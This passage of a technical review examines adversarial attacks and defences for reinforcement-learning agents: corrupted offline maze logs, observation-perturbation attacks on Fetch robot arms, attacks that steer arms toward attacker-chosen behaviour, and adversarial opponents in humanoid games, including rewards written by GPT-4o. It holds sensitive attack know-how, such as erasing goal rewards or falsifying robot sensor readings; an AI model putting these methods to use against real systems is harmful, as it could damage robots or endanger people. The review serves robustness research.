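The Huber loss suits this problem well because it limits the influence of large errors, which moves the estimate from the mean towards the median. Away from the goal, about 80% of the logged rewards are still 0, so the median is 0 and the false attractions largely disappear. On the medium play log, RIQL scored 61.0 with false rewards and 64.6 with false actions, so it seems to have lost little to the reward noise. But on the medium diverse log, it averaged 22.9 with a standard deviation of 17.9, which suggests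 that some training runs learned to reach the goal and others didn't.

Taking the median could also discard the true reward. If the learner groups the goal with nearby places where the reward is 0, the rewards of 1 are the outliers. None of these experiments tests how small the share of goal transitions can be before RIQL fails.

### False positions

The maze agents' high sensitivity to false observations and next states more likely comes from the log recording the ant's position than from the sparse reward. The noise added to each number is scaled to that number's spread over the whole log, and positions in a large maze are widely spread. In a maze 30 metres across, evenly spread positions have a standard deviation of about 8.7 metres. Noise at the original scale could move a logged position by up to that distance, often through a wall. At a scale of 0.3, the noise could still move the position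 by 2.6 metres.

If noise changes a recorded next state to one on the far side of a wall, the data appear to show a shortcut. Offline learning in these mazes relies on stitching together pieces of different runs, so one false shortcut can spoil the planned route from every state that leads to it. In a running-robot task, the same kind of noise changes joint angles and speeds by amounts within their normal range. Because the two tasks differ in more than their rewards, a fair comparison of sparse and dense rewards would need to test both in the same maze, with the same recorded runs and the same noise.

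### Deleting the data that matters

Yang and colleagues used only random corruption in the mazes. Reversing the sign of a random 20% of the rewards would leave the zeros unchanged and reduce the average reward at the goal to 0.6. An attacker who could choose which transitions to change would need only the few at the goal, because erasing the rewards there would leave an ordinary offline learner with no reward to learn from.

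Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data*, ran a related test on the large diverse log, but with an agent that could also practise in the maze. They removed all rewards from the log, so the agent had to find the goal itself, with the log only as a guide. The agent labels each logged transition with its current prediction of the reward plus a bonus for unfamiliarity. To measure unfamiliarity, it trains one network to imitate a second, frozen network with random weights. The imitation is poor on inputs that the first network has rarely been trained on. The bonus draws the agent towards places in the log that it hasn't yet visited.

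They damaged the log in three ways:

- **No data near the goal.** The agent never succeeded, because nothing in the log drew it to the missing area. It learned the task once the researchers also paid the bonus for unfamiliar states that the agent met during its own practice.
- **No moves towards the goal.** They deleted every transition that went up or right, so no combination of logged steps could lead from the start to the goal. The agent still performed well, while a comparison agent with the log's true rewards but no bonus failed.
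- **Only 1% of the data.** The agent largely matched the comparison agent.

The position of the missing data mattered far more than the amount. Losing 99% of the log at random did little harm, but losing the data from one small area stopped the agent completely. A log of a running robot has no critical area, because the agent can learn what earns a reward from any stretch of running. The result also depends on the agent practicing, and Li and colleagues describe data this poor as inadequate for ordinary offline learning.

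### Newer studies without mazes

Later work on corrupted logs has mostly moved to other tasks. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran their main experiments on three groups of tasks from D4RL: the running robots; Kitchen, in which an arm completes a series of household tasks; and Adroit, in which a hand opens a door, hammers a nail and moves a ball. They corrupted 30% of the data at a scale of 1.0. They also kept only 10% of the running logs and 1% of the Adroit logs to test the effect of scarce data.

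The Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) adds three protections to DT. It randomly blanks out parts of the network's internal representation of its inputs during training, gives less weight to actions and rewards that it predicts badly, and replaces the worst-fitting logged values with its own predictions. Under random corruption, RDT averaged 57.8, DT 45.1, BC 31.1 and RIQL 29.3. With so little data, RIQL did slightly worse than BC.

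This choice of tasks favours DT. In Yang and colleagues' maze tests, DT, the model RDT builds on, scored 0.0 on every log. The vulnerability to false rewards seen in the mazes also doesn't appear in Kitchen. With corrupted rewards, BC averaged 36.3 on the three Kitchen tasks and RIQL averaged 46.3, and RIQL did worse when states or actions were corrupted instead. Copying alone earns a reasonable score in Kitchen, which also gives credit for each completed part of the job, whereas an ant that gets most of the way through a maze earns nothing.

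*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three groups of tasks for its main experiments, with the same rate and scale of corruption. The method repairs the log before any agent learns from it, using two diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. The first model trains on short stretches of the log with enough added noise to mask most of the difference between clean and corrupted entries. It then flags the entries in the original log that seem noisiest. The second model trains on the remaining entries and reconstructs the flagged ones.

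The table gives average scores over 12 tasks under random corruption, before and after the repair.

| Algorithm | States corrupted | States, actions and rewards corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 → 15.4 | 0.9 → 10.2 |
| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 19.0 → 34.0 |
| RIQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 22.9 → 37.0 |
| DT | 45.0 → 58.3 | 32.7 → 41.0 |
| RDT | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.8 → 55.7 |

Every algorithm improved, and DT with a repaired log slightly outperformed RDT with the unrepaired log when only the states were corrupted. Liu and colleagues also found that deleting the corrupted entries wasn't enough to restore performance, particularly with small logs, because the gaps break up the sequence of events.

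Mazes would be a hard test for both repair methods. RDT and ADG look for entries that don't fit the rest of the data, and in a sparse-reward log the true reward at the goal is also an exception. A model that hasn't learned to associate the reward with the goal's position might wrongly change it to zero.

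## Robot-arm tasks scored by success or failure

The arm in the Fetch tasks has a fixed base and can't fall over. To make it fail, an attacker has to keep the gripper, or the object the arm is moving, away from the target. The target's position changes every episode, and the policy receives it only as part of its input, so the attacker can falsify that position as well as the arm's own.

### The four Fetch tasks

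In each task the arm has 50 steps, or two seconds of simulated time, to bring something to a target. The arm receives the target's x, y and z coordinates alongside its ordinary observation. Each action consists of four numbers, three that move the gripper and one that opens or closes it.

| Task | What the arm has to do | Numbers in the observation |
|---|---|---|
| FetchReach | Move the gripper to a point in space | 10 |
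| FetchPush | Push a box across a table with the fingers locked | 25 |
| FetchSlide | Hit a puck so that it slides and stops at a target out of reach | 25 |
| FetchPickAndPlace, or FetchPick | Grasp a box and carry it to a point on or above the table | 25 |

According to the Farama Foundation's *Reach* page, the task has two official reward versions. The sparse version gives 0 when the gripper is within 5 centimetres of the target and −1 at every other step. The dense version gives the negative of the gripper's distance from the target in metres. The Farama Foundation's *Slide* and *Pick And Place* pages describe the same two rewards, but with the object's distance from the target instead of the gripper's. Reaching the target doesn't end the episode, so under the sparse reward an arm that overshoots goes back to receiving −1 per step.

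FetchReach is easy partly because the target is never more than 15 centimetres from the gripper's starting point along any axis. About 2% of the possible targets, by volume, are within 5 centimetres of the start, which is close enough to count as a success before the arm moves.

Researchers often change a task's rules but keep its name. *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (2021), for example, gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the goal and then ends the episode.

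The harder tasks can be difficult to learn even with a dense reward. In *To the Max* (2024), TD3, a refinement of DDPG, failed completely to learn FetchPush and FetchSlide from the dense reward, even with 100 steps per episode. A version that maximised the highest single reward in an episode, instead of the sum of rewards, learned both tasks.

### Learning from missed targets

Agents usually learn the sparse versions by hindsight relabelling, introduced as hindsight experience replay. Suppose the arm pushes a box towards point A but the box stops at point B, 20 centimetres away, so no step of the run counts as a success. The learner takes a recorded step, replaces goal A with a place the box reached later in the same run, such as B, and recomputes the reward. The last steps now count as successes at reaching B. The Fetch software makes this possible by letting the learner call the reward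 function with any goal.

After enough relabelled runs, the agent can move the box to whatever position is given as the goal. Plappert and colleagues note that relabelling has a possible flaw because it doesn't distinguish luck from skill. If an action threw the box somewhere at random, the learner would treat the landing place as the goal and the action as perfect. They hadn't seen this cause trouble in practice.

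### Why a value function is a poor guide here

Robust Sarsa and similar attacks search for a false observation that lowers the victim's Q-value. *ReRoGCRL* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2023; published at AAAI 2024) argues that these attacks are less effective on goal-reaching tasks because nearly every reward is zero, which makes the learned Q-values inaccurate. An attack that follows the gradient of those Q-values therefore changes the observation in a poor direction.

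Suppose the gripper is ten steps from its target and covers 5 centimetres a step. Under the sparse reward, it earns 1 point for every step it spends at the target. With a discount factor of 0.98, wasting one step then lowers the true value by 2%. Under the dense reward, the same wasted step increases the total penalty by about 17%. A learned Q-function that is off by 5% could still rank the good action above the wasted one in the dense case, but perhaps not in the sparse case.

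Yin and colleagues' own attack uses only the policy, since a deployed robot has no need for its value network.

### The semi-contrastive attack

The attack targets the victim's internal representation of its inputs, ψ(s, g), which is the 256 numbers that the policy network's first layer computes from the state s and goal g. The attacker picks an input that should mean something very different, called the negative tuple, and alters the observation to move its representation towards that of the negative tuple. Yin and colleagues build the negative tuple by flipping the sign of the state, the goal or both, which gives (−s, g), (s, −g) or (−s, −g).

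When the attacker may alter only the state, each step of the search is

ŝ ← ŝ + α ∇ [ψ(ŝ, g)ᵀ ψ(s⁻, g⁻)]

Here ŝ is the false state, which starts at the true one, (s⁻, g⁻) is the negative tuple, and α is the step size. The experiments used ten steps with α = 0.01, and also included a one-step version. The attack then clips every number to within 0.1 of its true value. Contrastive attacks on image classifiers normally also push an input away from similar examples. Yin and colleagues dropped that half because it is hard to say which robot states count as similar, so they call the attack semi-contrastive.

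A negative tuple only sets the direction of the push, so it needn't describe a possible situation. In FetchReach, for example, the gripper starts at about (1.34, 0.75, 0.56) metres, and flipping the signs of these coordinates would put it behind the robot and below the floor.

The first layer consists of ReLU units, which output zero unless their weighted input is positive. A unit therefore contributes to the gradient only if it is active for both the real input and the negative tuple. If no unit is active for both, the gradient is zero and the attack leaves the observation unchanged.

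### What the attacks did

Yin and colleagues trained the victim agents offline, on logs of either random behaviour or a mix of 90% random and 10% expert behaviour. They trained five agents with each of three methods. DDPG used relabelled goals to learn a Q-function and a policy. GCSL relabelled the goals and learned to copy the logged actions. GoFAR, introduced in *How Far I'll Go* (2022), estimated rewards with a network trained to recognise states that match a goal, and used no relabelling.

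The scores are discounted returns, with each step on target earning 1 point before discounting. At the paper's discount factor of 0.98, an arm that was on target for all 50 steps would score 31.8. In the table below, the attacker alters only the state, and the semi-contrastive attack uses the tuple (−s, −g). Cells with two numbers give the score for the one-step version, then the ten-step version.

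| Task | Victim | No attack | Random noise | Value-guided | Semi-contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FetchPick | DDPG | 14.8 | 16.7 | 19.6 / 19.9 | 7.8 / 10.5 |
| | GoFAR | 21.0 | 19.9 | 20.1 / 18.9 | 16.7 / 15.7 |
| FetchPush | DDPG | 12.8 | 13.6 | 17.2 / 15.4 | 6.4 / 5.4 |
| | GoFAR | 18.4 | 16.1 | 15.5 / 13.7 | 8.2 / 10.6 |
| FetchReach | DDPG | 29.9 | 28.9 | 24.2 / 20.1 | 2.0 / 1.9 |
| | GoFAR | 27.8 | 27.6 | 27.2 / 27.2 | 15.7 / 11.2 |
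| FetchSlide | DDPG | 0.58 | 1.89 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| | GoFAR | 2.55 | 1.23 | 0.77 / 1.13 | 0.00 / 0.09 |

The value-guided attack improved the DDPG arm's return on FetchPick from 14.8 to 19.9. The gap is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The semi-contrastive attack cut the same arm's return to 7.8.

Poor Q-values are one explanation, but there are two others. First, the DDPG arm was mediocre even without an attack, and random noise raised its average a little, so a change in an arbitrary direction could help it. Second, the value-guided attack may have been weak. The formula in Yin and colleagues' paper evaluates Q at the false state, a mistake that Zhang and colleagues had corrected in 2020. An attack using this formula finds a state that would be bad to be in, instead of a false reading that would cause a bad action. Nobody ran the corrected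 attack on these arms or compared them with arms trained on the dense reward, so the experiment doesn't establish that sparse rewards caused the result.

GCSL was the hardest of the three to attack on FetchReach. It scored 22.0 without an attack and 23.5 under the ten-step semi-contrastive attack. This may be partly because it has no Q-function, although GoFAR lost 60% of its score and its policy doesn't learn by maximising a Q-function either.

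In the paper's FetchSlide results, the attack reduced DDPG's return by 100%. The return was only 0.58 before the attack, less than 2% of the maximum, so DDPG had hardly learned the task and the percentage drop is almost no evidence about its robustness.

These returns measure time on target, which isn't quite the same as success. A FetchReach return of 29.9 fits an arm that arrives after about two steps and stays. A return of 1.9 could come from an arm that succeeds fully in 6% of episodes, one that arrives around step 45 every time, or one that briefly passes through the target early on. Reporting the share of episodes that end on target would distinguish the arm that succeeds in 6% of episodes from the one that always arrives late.

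### How much a budget of 0.1 allows

Yin and colleagues don't specify whether the 0.1 limit applies to raw coordinates or to rescaled inputs. In raw coordinates, which are in metres, the attacker could misreport the gripper's position by 10 centimetres along each axis. That is twice the tolerance for success, so even an arm with a perfect policy would stop too far from the target and fail. Random noise of the same size does much less harm because its errors cancel over successive steps. If the limit does apply to raw coordinates, the collapse on FetchReach is partly due to an attack that no policy relying on its current reading could withstand. Repeating the test with a constant false offset would show how much of the collapse this explains.

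In the appendix, the ten-step attack reduced DDPG's FetchReach return to 1.9 when it altered the state and to 6.1 when it altered the goal, but the return was 24.7 when it altered both. This looks wrong at first, because an attacker who can alter both can leave one alone, and so should do at least as well as an attacker who can alter only one.

A likely reason is that the two errors cancel. To reach a target, the arm needs the difference between the target's position and its own. The tuple (−s, −g) shifts both observed positions in similar directions, so the difference changes little and the arm still moves the right way. The paper doesn't discuss this, but the explanation suggests that attacks on goal-reaching agents should aim to change the difference between the two positions instead of treating the inputs as one long list.

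### The two-part defence

The simpler part, which Yin and colleagues call semi-contrastive adversarial augmentation, applies the attack during training. For each batch of logged steps, the learner computes the false inputs, then updates the policy and Q-function on the true and false inputs together.

The other part repairs an existing method, SimSR, which trains the network to represent two situations similarly if they lead to similar rewards. SimSR measures the distance M between two representations as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, and trains it towards

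M(x₁, x₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ M(x₁′, x₂′)

where x₁ and x₂ are two state-goal pairs, r₁ and r₂ their rewards, and x₁′ and x₂′ the pairs that follow. With sparse rewards, |r₁ − r₂| is nearly always zero. The network could then satisfy most of these equations by giving every situation the same representation, which would be useless for control.

The sensitivity-aware regulariser replaces the missing reward term, |r₁ − r₂|, with the difference between two representations' sensitivities, where sensitivity is how far a representation moves per unit of change in its input. It does this separately for changes in the state and in the goal. The method assumes that physically close situations have similar sensitivities and distant ones have different sensitivities, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

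The table gives the lowest average return under any of the five attacks in the paper's full results.

| Task | Victim | Undefended | Augmentation | SimSR | SimSR + regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FetchPick | DDPG | 7.8 | 14.5 | 15.7 | 16.8 |
| | GoFAR | 15.7 | 14.7 | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| FetchPush | DDPG | 5.4 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| | GoFAR | 8.2 | 8.0 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| FetchReach | DDPG | 1.9 | 27.7 | 26.8 | 27.5 |
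| | GoFAR | 11.2 | 14.0 | 27.9 | 27.8 |
| FetchSlide | DDPG | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | GoFAR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 1.47 |

Augmentation restored the DDPG arm's FetchReach return from 1.9 to 27.7 and left its clean score unchanged at 29.9. It did little for GoFAR.

The defended and undefended scores may not be directly comparable, though. Yin and colleagues write that they negated only the state in the defence tests, while the undefended scores come from negating both state and goal. With only the state negated, the undefended DDPG arm scored 6.1 on FetchReach, so the gain from augmentation would still be very large. But the undefended GoFAR arm's lowest score would be 27.2, and augmentation would have halved it.

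A more serious problem with the regulariser's results is that, in seven of the eight combinations of task and victim, the average score and standard deviation under both versions of the semi-contrastive attack match the clean results to two decimal places. Even robust agents would behave slightly differently if their inputs changed, so the identical scores suggest that the attack didn't alter the inputs at all. This happens when no first-layer unit is active for both the real input and the negative tuple. The results therefore don't show whether the agents are robust or only give this attack no gradient to follow. Testing them with a learned attacker such as SA-RL, which doesn't use the victim's gradients, could show which is true.

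### A learned attacker on FetchReach

Zheng and colleagues ran SA-RL and IMAP, which adds an exploration bonus to SA-RL, on an undefended FetchReach arm. A success scores close to 1, so these scores aren't on the same scale as the returns above. The failure rates are estimates from the averages and standard deviations.

| Attack | Average score | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|
| None, or random noise | 0.99 | 0% |
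| SA-RL | 0.31 | about 65% |
| State coverage | −0.10 | 100% |
| Policy coverage | −0.10 | 100% |
| Risk | 0.73 | about 28% |
| Divergence | 0.51 | about 49% |

With either coverage bonus, the attacker made the FetchReach arm miss its target in all 1,000 test episodes. A trained arm moves a few centimetres and then holds still, so forcing it into almost any unfamiliar position both earns the bonus and makes it miss. In the ant mazes, the attacker can earn some of the bonus without interfering, and there state coverage barely improved on SA-RL and policy coverage did slightly worse.

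The risk bonus did worse than no bonus, perhaps for the same reason as in the U-maze. Every target is near the starting state, so the attacker loses little of the bonus by letting the arm succeed.

Without a bonus, SA-RL made the arm fail in most episodes, presumably because ordinary trial and error sometimes pushes a gripper more than 5 centimetres off target. Zheng and colleagues tested only one arm task, FetchReach, and an arm that has to grasp or push something might fail in quite different ways.

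### Steering an arm towards a chosen behaviour

An attacker may want a robot to do something specific, not just fail. A robot that swings into a person is more dangerous than one that stops short of its target, yet both would score zero on a success-only task. In *RAT* (AAAI 2025), Bai, Liu and colleagues trained attackers to produce a particular behaviour in robot arms from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks such as closing drawers and turning taps.

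RAT trains three networks together. The "intention policy" controls the arm directly and learns the behaviour the attacker wants. Its reward comes from comparisons between pairs of short clips. If R(A) is the total estimated reward for clip A, the model predicts that a judge prefers A to B with probability

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

and adjusts its reward estimates to match the judge's choices. The paper describes these as human preferences, but in the experiments a script that always answered correctly stood in for the human.

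A second network, the adversary, alters the victim's observations so that the victim acts as the intention policy would. It minimises

E[ h(s) · D_KL( π_v(· | ŝ) ‖ π_θ(· | s) ) ]

where π_v is the victim acting on the false state ŝ, π_θ is the intention policy acting on the true state s, and D_KL measures how much their action distributions differ. The third network sets the weights h(s), which give more importance to states where matching the intended action matters most.

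SA-RL's adversary must find a sequence of false readings that produces the desired outcome by trial and error, which is hard when that outcome is rare. RAT avoids this problem by giving its adversary a target action in every state, so the adversary can improve before the victim has ever done what the attacker wants. However, RAT requires access to the victim's policy network because its adversary needs gradients through that network.

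Bai and colleagues tested attacks with two aims. In the "manipulation" tests, the attacker had to make the arm bring an object within 5 centimetres of a place far from the intended target. In the "opposite" tests, the attacker had to make the arm do the reverse of what it had learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it. The table gives the share of episodes in which the attack succeeded. SA-RL and PA-AD learned from the same kind of estimated reward as RAT, except in the columns marked "true", where they learned from the exact reward for the attacker's aim.

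| Aim | Task | RAT | SA-RL | SA-RL, true | PA-AD | PA-AD, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Door Lock | 87% | 39.5% | 76.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| | Window Close | 72.5% | 23.5% | 99% | 0.5% | 0% |
| | Drawer Close | 76% | 4% | 57.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | Faucet Close | 91% | 4.5% | 66.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Opposite | Door Lock | 99% | 2% | 8% | 10% | 9.5% |
| | Window Close | 99% | 20% | 63% | 55% | 38.5% |
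| | Drawer Close | 92% | 63% | 81% | 79% | 88.5% |
| | Faucet Close | 96% | 8% | 7% | 32% | 19% |

RAT did best in seven of the eight tests, usually by a wide margin. (The paper describes the scores as averages over 30 episodes, which can't produce a figure such as 0.5%, so there were probably more.) SA-RL and PA-AD could score low even if they stopped the arm from doing its job. For example, an attack that made the arm flail would count as a failure here but as a complete success in Zheng and colleagues' experiments.

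Most of RAT's strength comes from the intention policy. Removing it lowered the success rate from 99.1% to 21.7% on one drawer-opening test and from 84.4% to zero on a tap-opening test. Removing the weights had a much smaller effect. It lowered the success rate by between 1 and 11 percentage points on three tests and raised it by 5 points on the fourth.

Bai and colleagues also used RAT to train more robust arms. They either replaced the attacker in ATLA with RAT or added RAT's intention policy to WocaR's worst-case estimate. Averaged over three attacks, the RAT version of WocaR scored 2,052 on Faucet Close and 1,541 on Faucet Open, compared with 825 and 522 for ordinary ATLA. The RAT version of ATLA scored 465 on Faucet Open, lower than ordinary ATLA. The paper doesn't report how these agents scored without attacks, so the higher scores could reflect greater skill at the tasks as well as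 greater robustness.

Returns that high also mean the arms received reward at many steps. Bai and colleagues scored their attacks by success or failure, but they trained the arms to resist those attacks using a reward much closer to a dense one.

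## Two-robot contests decided by win or loss

In the two-humanoid games, the attacker controls the opposing robot instead of falsifying the victim's observations. Researchers have trained such attackers in several ways on the same few games, with largely the same victims and rules for winning. The attacker's reward ranges from the result of each game alone to a long formula written by a language model.

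### The games and how the victims learned them

In YouShallNotPass, the runner and the blocker start face to face, and the blocker wins if the runner hasn't crossed the finish line within 500 steps, even if the runner simply fell over. In the KickAndDefend penalty shootout, the kicker, the goalkeeper and the ball start in random positions. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise, the goalkeeper wins if it has stayed within 3 units of the goal. The victims are the runner and the kicker.

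The games come from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), which tested whether competition alone could produce complex physical skills. A win was worth 1,000 points and a loss −1,000, with some exceptions. A blocker that stopped the runner got 1,000 points if it was still standing at the end and 0 if it had fallen. A successful goalkeeper earned 500 extra for touching the ball and another 500 for staying upright, which made its defending look more realistic.

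The agents learned by self-play, each training against copies of its opponent. Bansal and colleagues picked these copies at random from earlier stages of training. When they always used the latest copy, one agent pulled ahead early and the other never recovered.

An untrained humanoid can't walk, so it would almost never win a game by chance. The researchers therefore began with a dense reward for basic skills and gradually replaced it with the result of the game:

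r_t = α_t s_t + (1 − α_t) R, where R counts only on the last step

Here s_t is the dense reward for behaviours such as standing and moving forward, R is the reward for winning or losing, and α_t falls steadily from 1 to 0. The dense reward usually lasted for only 10–15% of training. Agents that kept it throughout lost clearly to those that didn't. Among the agents that kept it, goalkeepers learned to stand up without defending, and kickers carried the ball towards the goal, which made them easy to stop.

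### Winning without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues used PPO to train attackers against the agents that Bansal and colleagues had released. Those agents had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million steps, while the attackers trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many. At the end of each game, an attacker received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. It could watch the victim act but had no access to its network. Unlike the original blocker, the attacker received no penalty for lying down.

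The attackers beat most of the victims. In YouShallNotPass, the best of five attackers won 86% of 1,000 games, while the normal blocker, trained by self-play, won 47%. The attacker never stood up but flailed on the ground in odd positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why the attacker beat the runner, Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position and left the runner otherwise unchanged. This "masked" runner won 99% of its games against the same attacker, so the attacker had been winning because of what the runner saw of its body. Seeing the opponent is normally useful, since the masked runner lost 78% of its games against the normal blocker, compared with 47% for the unmasked runner.

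The attacker evidently won by finding particular postures that the runner handled badly, not just by behaving strangely. An opponent that moved at random or lay lifeless won less than 1% of games. The researchers also measured how unusual the activity inside the runner's network was compared with ordinary games. The attacker caused the most unusual activity, but random opponents came close even though they almost never won.

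The attack was less successful when the rules restricted it. In a sumo game between humanoids, a robot that falls loses immediately, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents did. Attacks on four-legged sumo robots mostly failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the victim receives only 15 inputs describing the attacker's joint positions, compared with 24 in the humanoid game.

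*Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) compares the results to rock-paper-scissors. The attacker beats the normal runner but loses to the masked one, and the masked runner does worse than the normal one against an ordinary blocker. Self-play works best when players can be ranked from weakest to strongest, so that beating earlier opponents is a sign of general progress. The normal runner had beaten a long series of earlier opponents without learning to deal with the attacker.

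### A bonus for disturbing the runner

Zheng and colleagues trained the same kind of attacker with and without both IMAP's policy coverage bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and bias reduction. Adding both raised the attacker's win rate from 59.64% to 83.91% in YouShallNotPass and from 47.02% to 56.96% in KickAndDefend.

The bonus also changed the attackers' behaviour in YouShallNotPass. Without it, the blocker collapsed and lay still, and the runner often got past. With it, the blocker learned to intercept the runner and make it fall.

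With two robots there are two sets of states to explore, and IMAP combines them as

J = (1 − ξ) J_attacker + ξ J_victim

where J_attacker rewards unfamiliar states of the attacker's own body and J_victim rewards unfamiliar states of the victim's. The attack worked well with ξ at 0.5 or 1. At ξ = 0, which leaves only the attacker's own states, the win rate fell back to about 60%, the same as with no bonus. (The paper's text names the attacker's term as the critical one, but these results point to the victim's.) This makes sense, because an attacker can reach endless new positions by writhing on the ground, whereas it has to disturb the runner to put the runner in a new position.

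The bonus may have helped more in YouShallNotPass because wins are harder to find there by chance. A random opponent wins less than 1% of games, so an attacker that learned nothing would win at most a few hundred of the roughly 40,000 full-length games in twenty million training steps. In KickAndDefend, random and lifeless goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of games in Gleave and colleagues' tests because the kicker often failed on its own, so an attacker has plenty of wins to learn from at the start. Zheng and colleagues point out that the goalkeeper also has less freedom, since it must stay near the goal.

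The 47% win rate in KickAndDefend is within the range that a goalkeeper achieves by doing nothing, so the attacker without a bonus may have learned very little. Even the 57% win rate is only modestly above that range.

Other researchers have given the attacker more information about the victim. The attack in *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also encouraged exploration, but it needed the victim's value function. Zheng and colleagues quote its win rate in YouShallNotPass as 76%. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, trained a second network to imitate the victim from recorded games, so that the attacker could anticipate the victim's moves in situations it had rarely seen. They report significantly higher rates of wins and draws than earlier attacks in YouShallNotPass, KickAndDefend and two sumo games.

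### Rewards written by a language model

An exploration bonus still leaves the attacker to discover for itself what leads to a win. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, instead used the language model GPT-4o to write a dense reward for the attacker. Their method, ARCS, works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o receives a description of the game, the robot's observations and the rules for winning, and writes four candidate reward functions as computer code.
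2. An attacker trains for a limited time on each candidate, while the software records its win rate and the size of each term in the reward.
3. A second GPT-4o prompt asks for the best candidate, based on these records.
4. The chosen code and its training record go into the prompt for the next round.

After four rounds and 32 calls to the model, the attacker trains in full on the chosen reward.

For YouShallNotPass, the final reward gives 15 points for a win and −6 for a loss, with a small cost for effort. It also adds a share of the game's own rewards and the following term at every step:

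12 × [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

Φ measures how promising the current position is. It combines a standing score, based on height and steadiness, with a blocking score, which is higher when the blocker is between the runner and the line and the runner has made little progress. The standing score's weight starts at 70% and falls to 30% as the attacker wins more often.

This form avoids the problem that Bansal and colleagues had with permanent dense rewards. If the attacker discounts later rewards by the same γ, each intermediate position's score is added once and subtracted once, so the shaping rewards over a game of T steps sum to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The blocker gets immediate feedback when it improves its position but can't accumulate reward by standing in a good place. It has some incentive to finish upright, but the win is still worth more.

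ARCS then adds a fine-tuning stage that concentrates on critical states, the moments when a mistake by the victim is most harmful to it. To find them, another policy learns which 20 to 40 of the victim's actions to replace with random ones to do the most damage. In YouShallNotPass, random actions at these moments raised the runner's failure rate from 52% to 79%, compared with 57% for the same number of random actions at arbitrary moments. During fine-tuning, the attacker earns extra reward at critical states for causing a large change in the victim's next action with only a small change in what the victim observes.

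Jiang and colleagues compared their rewards with Gleave and colleagues' plain reward for winning or losing, and with an objective Guo and colleagues proposed in 2021 that maximises the attacker's reward while minimising the victim's. The table gives the attacker's win rate in the three robot games. Its last column gives the rate at which the victim failed in the critical-state test when nobody altered its actions.

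| Game | Win or loss only | Guo and colleagues' objective | GPT-4o reward | GPT-4o reward with fine-tuning | Victim's failures, actions unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouShallNotPass | 51% | 74% | 80% | 85% | 52% |
| KickAndDefend | 68% | 80% | 87% | 91% | 48% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 37% | 51% | 60% | 65% | 65% |

The GPT-4o reward did best in every robot game and in three simulated driving tasks. In the driving tasks it beat the next-best reward by 10 to 18 percentage points. In the games it beat Guo and colleagues' objective by only 6 to 9 points, so most of the improvement over the plain reward in YouShallNotPass came without a language model. Fine-tuning added 4 to 8 points whichever of the three rewards the attacker started with.

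The large gap between the two alternatives is puzzling. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, maximising the attacker's reward is the same as minimising the victim's, and Zheng and colleagues left out Guo and colleagues' method for this reason. Bansal and colleagues' original rewards don't balance like this. A fallen blocker that stops the runner gets 0 while the runner gets −1,000, so an attacker trained only to maximise its own reward has less incentive to win while lying on the ground. If Jiang and colleagues used those rewards, the imbalance could explain much of the gap. Otherwise, the two methods should have scored about the same, and the difference would have to come from their settings or from chance.

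Jiang and colleagues don't name the opponent in the test shown in the table's last column, but the 52% there is close to the rate at which the runner loses to a normal blocker. So their plain attacker, at 51%, seems to have found no special weakness. In sumo, even the full method only matches the victim's ordinary failure rate, although the two figures may count draws differently.

The paper describes ARCS as a black-box attack, but ARCS needs more access than an opponent in a real match would have. The attacker sees the victim's observations, and the search for critical states overrides the victim's actions during training. The sumo prompt also gives GPT-4o the option of writing rewards that query the victim's policy on altered observations, though the final rewards for the three robot games don't include such queries. A developer testing their own robot would have all this access.

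Jiang and colleagues attribute the gains to rewards tailored to each victim's weaknesses. However, the YouShallNotPass formula describes what any good blocker should do: stay up, get in front of the runner and hold it back. Training records from games against the victim influenced the choice of formula, but that doesn't make it specific to that victim. A simple test would be to write a reward using one kicker and then use it to train an attacker against another.

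### What a higher win rate says about the victim

Gleave and colleagues describe an attacker's win rate as a lower limit on how exploitable the victim is. If an attacker wins 86% of games, the strongest possible opponent must win at least that many. Finding a stronger attack can only raise this limit.

The success of the plain win-or-loss attack depends heavily on how the attacker is trained. In YouShallNotPass, it won 86% of games for Gleave and colleagues, about 60% for Zheng and colleagues and 51% for Jiang and colleagues. Bansal and colleagues released only one trained runner for this game, so all three groups probably attacked the same one. The 35-point spread is larger than the gain from IMAP's bonus or ARCS's GPT-4o reward. IMAP won 84% of games and ARCS 85%, both below the original 86%. The evidence so far suggests that a better learning signal makes a known weakness easier to find,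 but it doesn't show that the runner is more vulnerable than attacks trained on the plain reward had already shown.

Win rates also don't show how the attacker wins, which matters more here than a difference of a few percentage points. Gleave and colleagues' masked runner had the same network and body as the normal one, and it beat the attacker almost every time. So the normal runner was physically able to win those games, and it lost because of a flaw in how it responded to what it saw.

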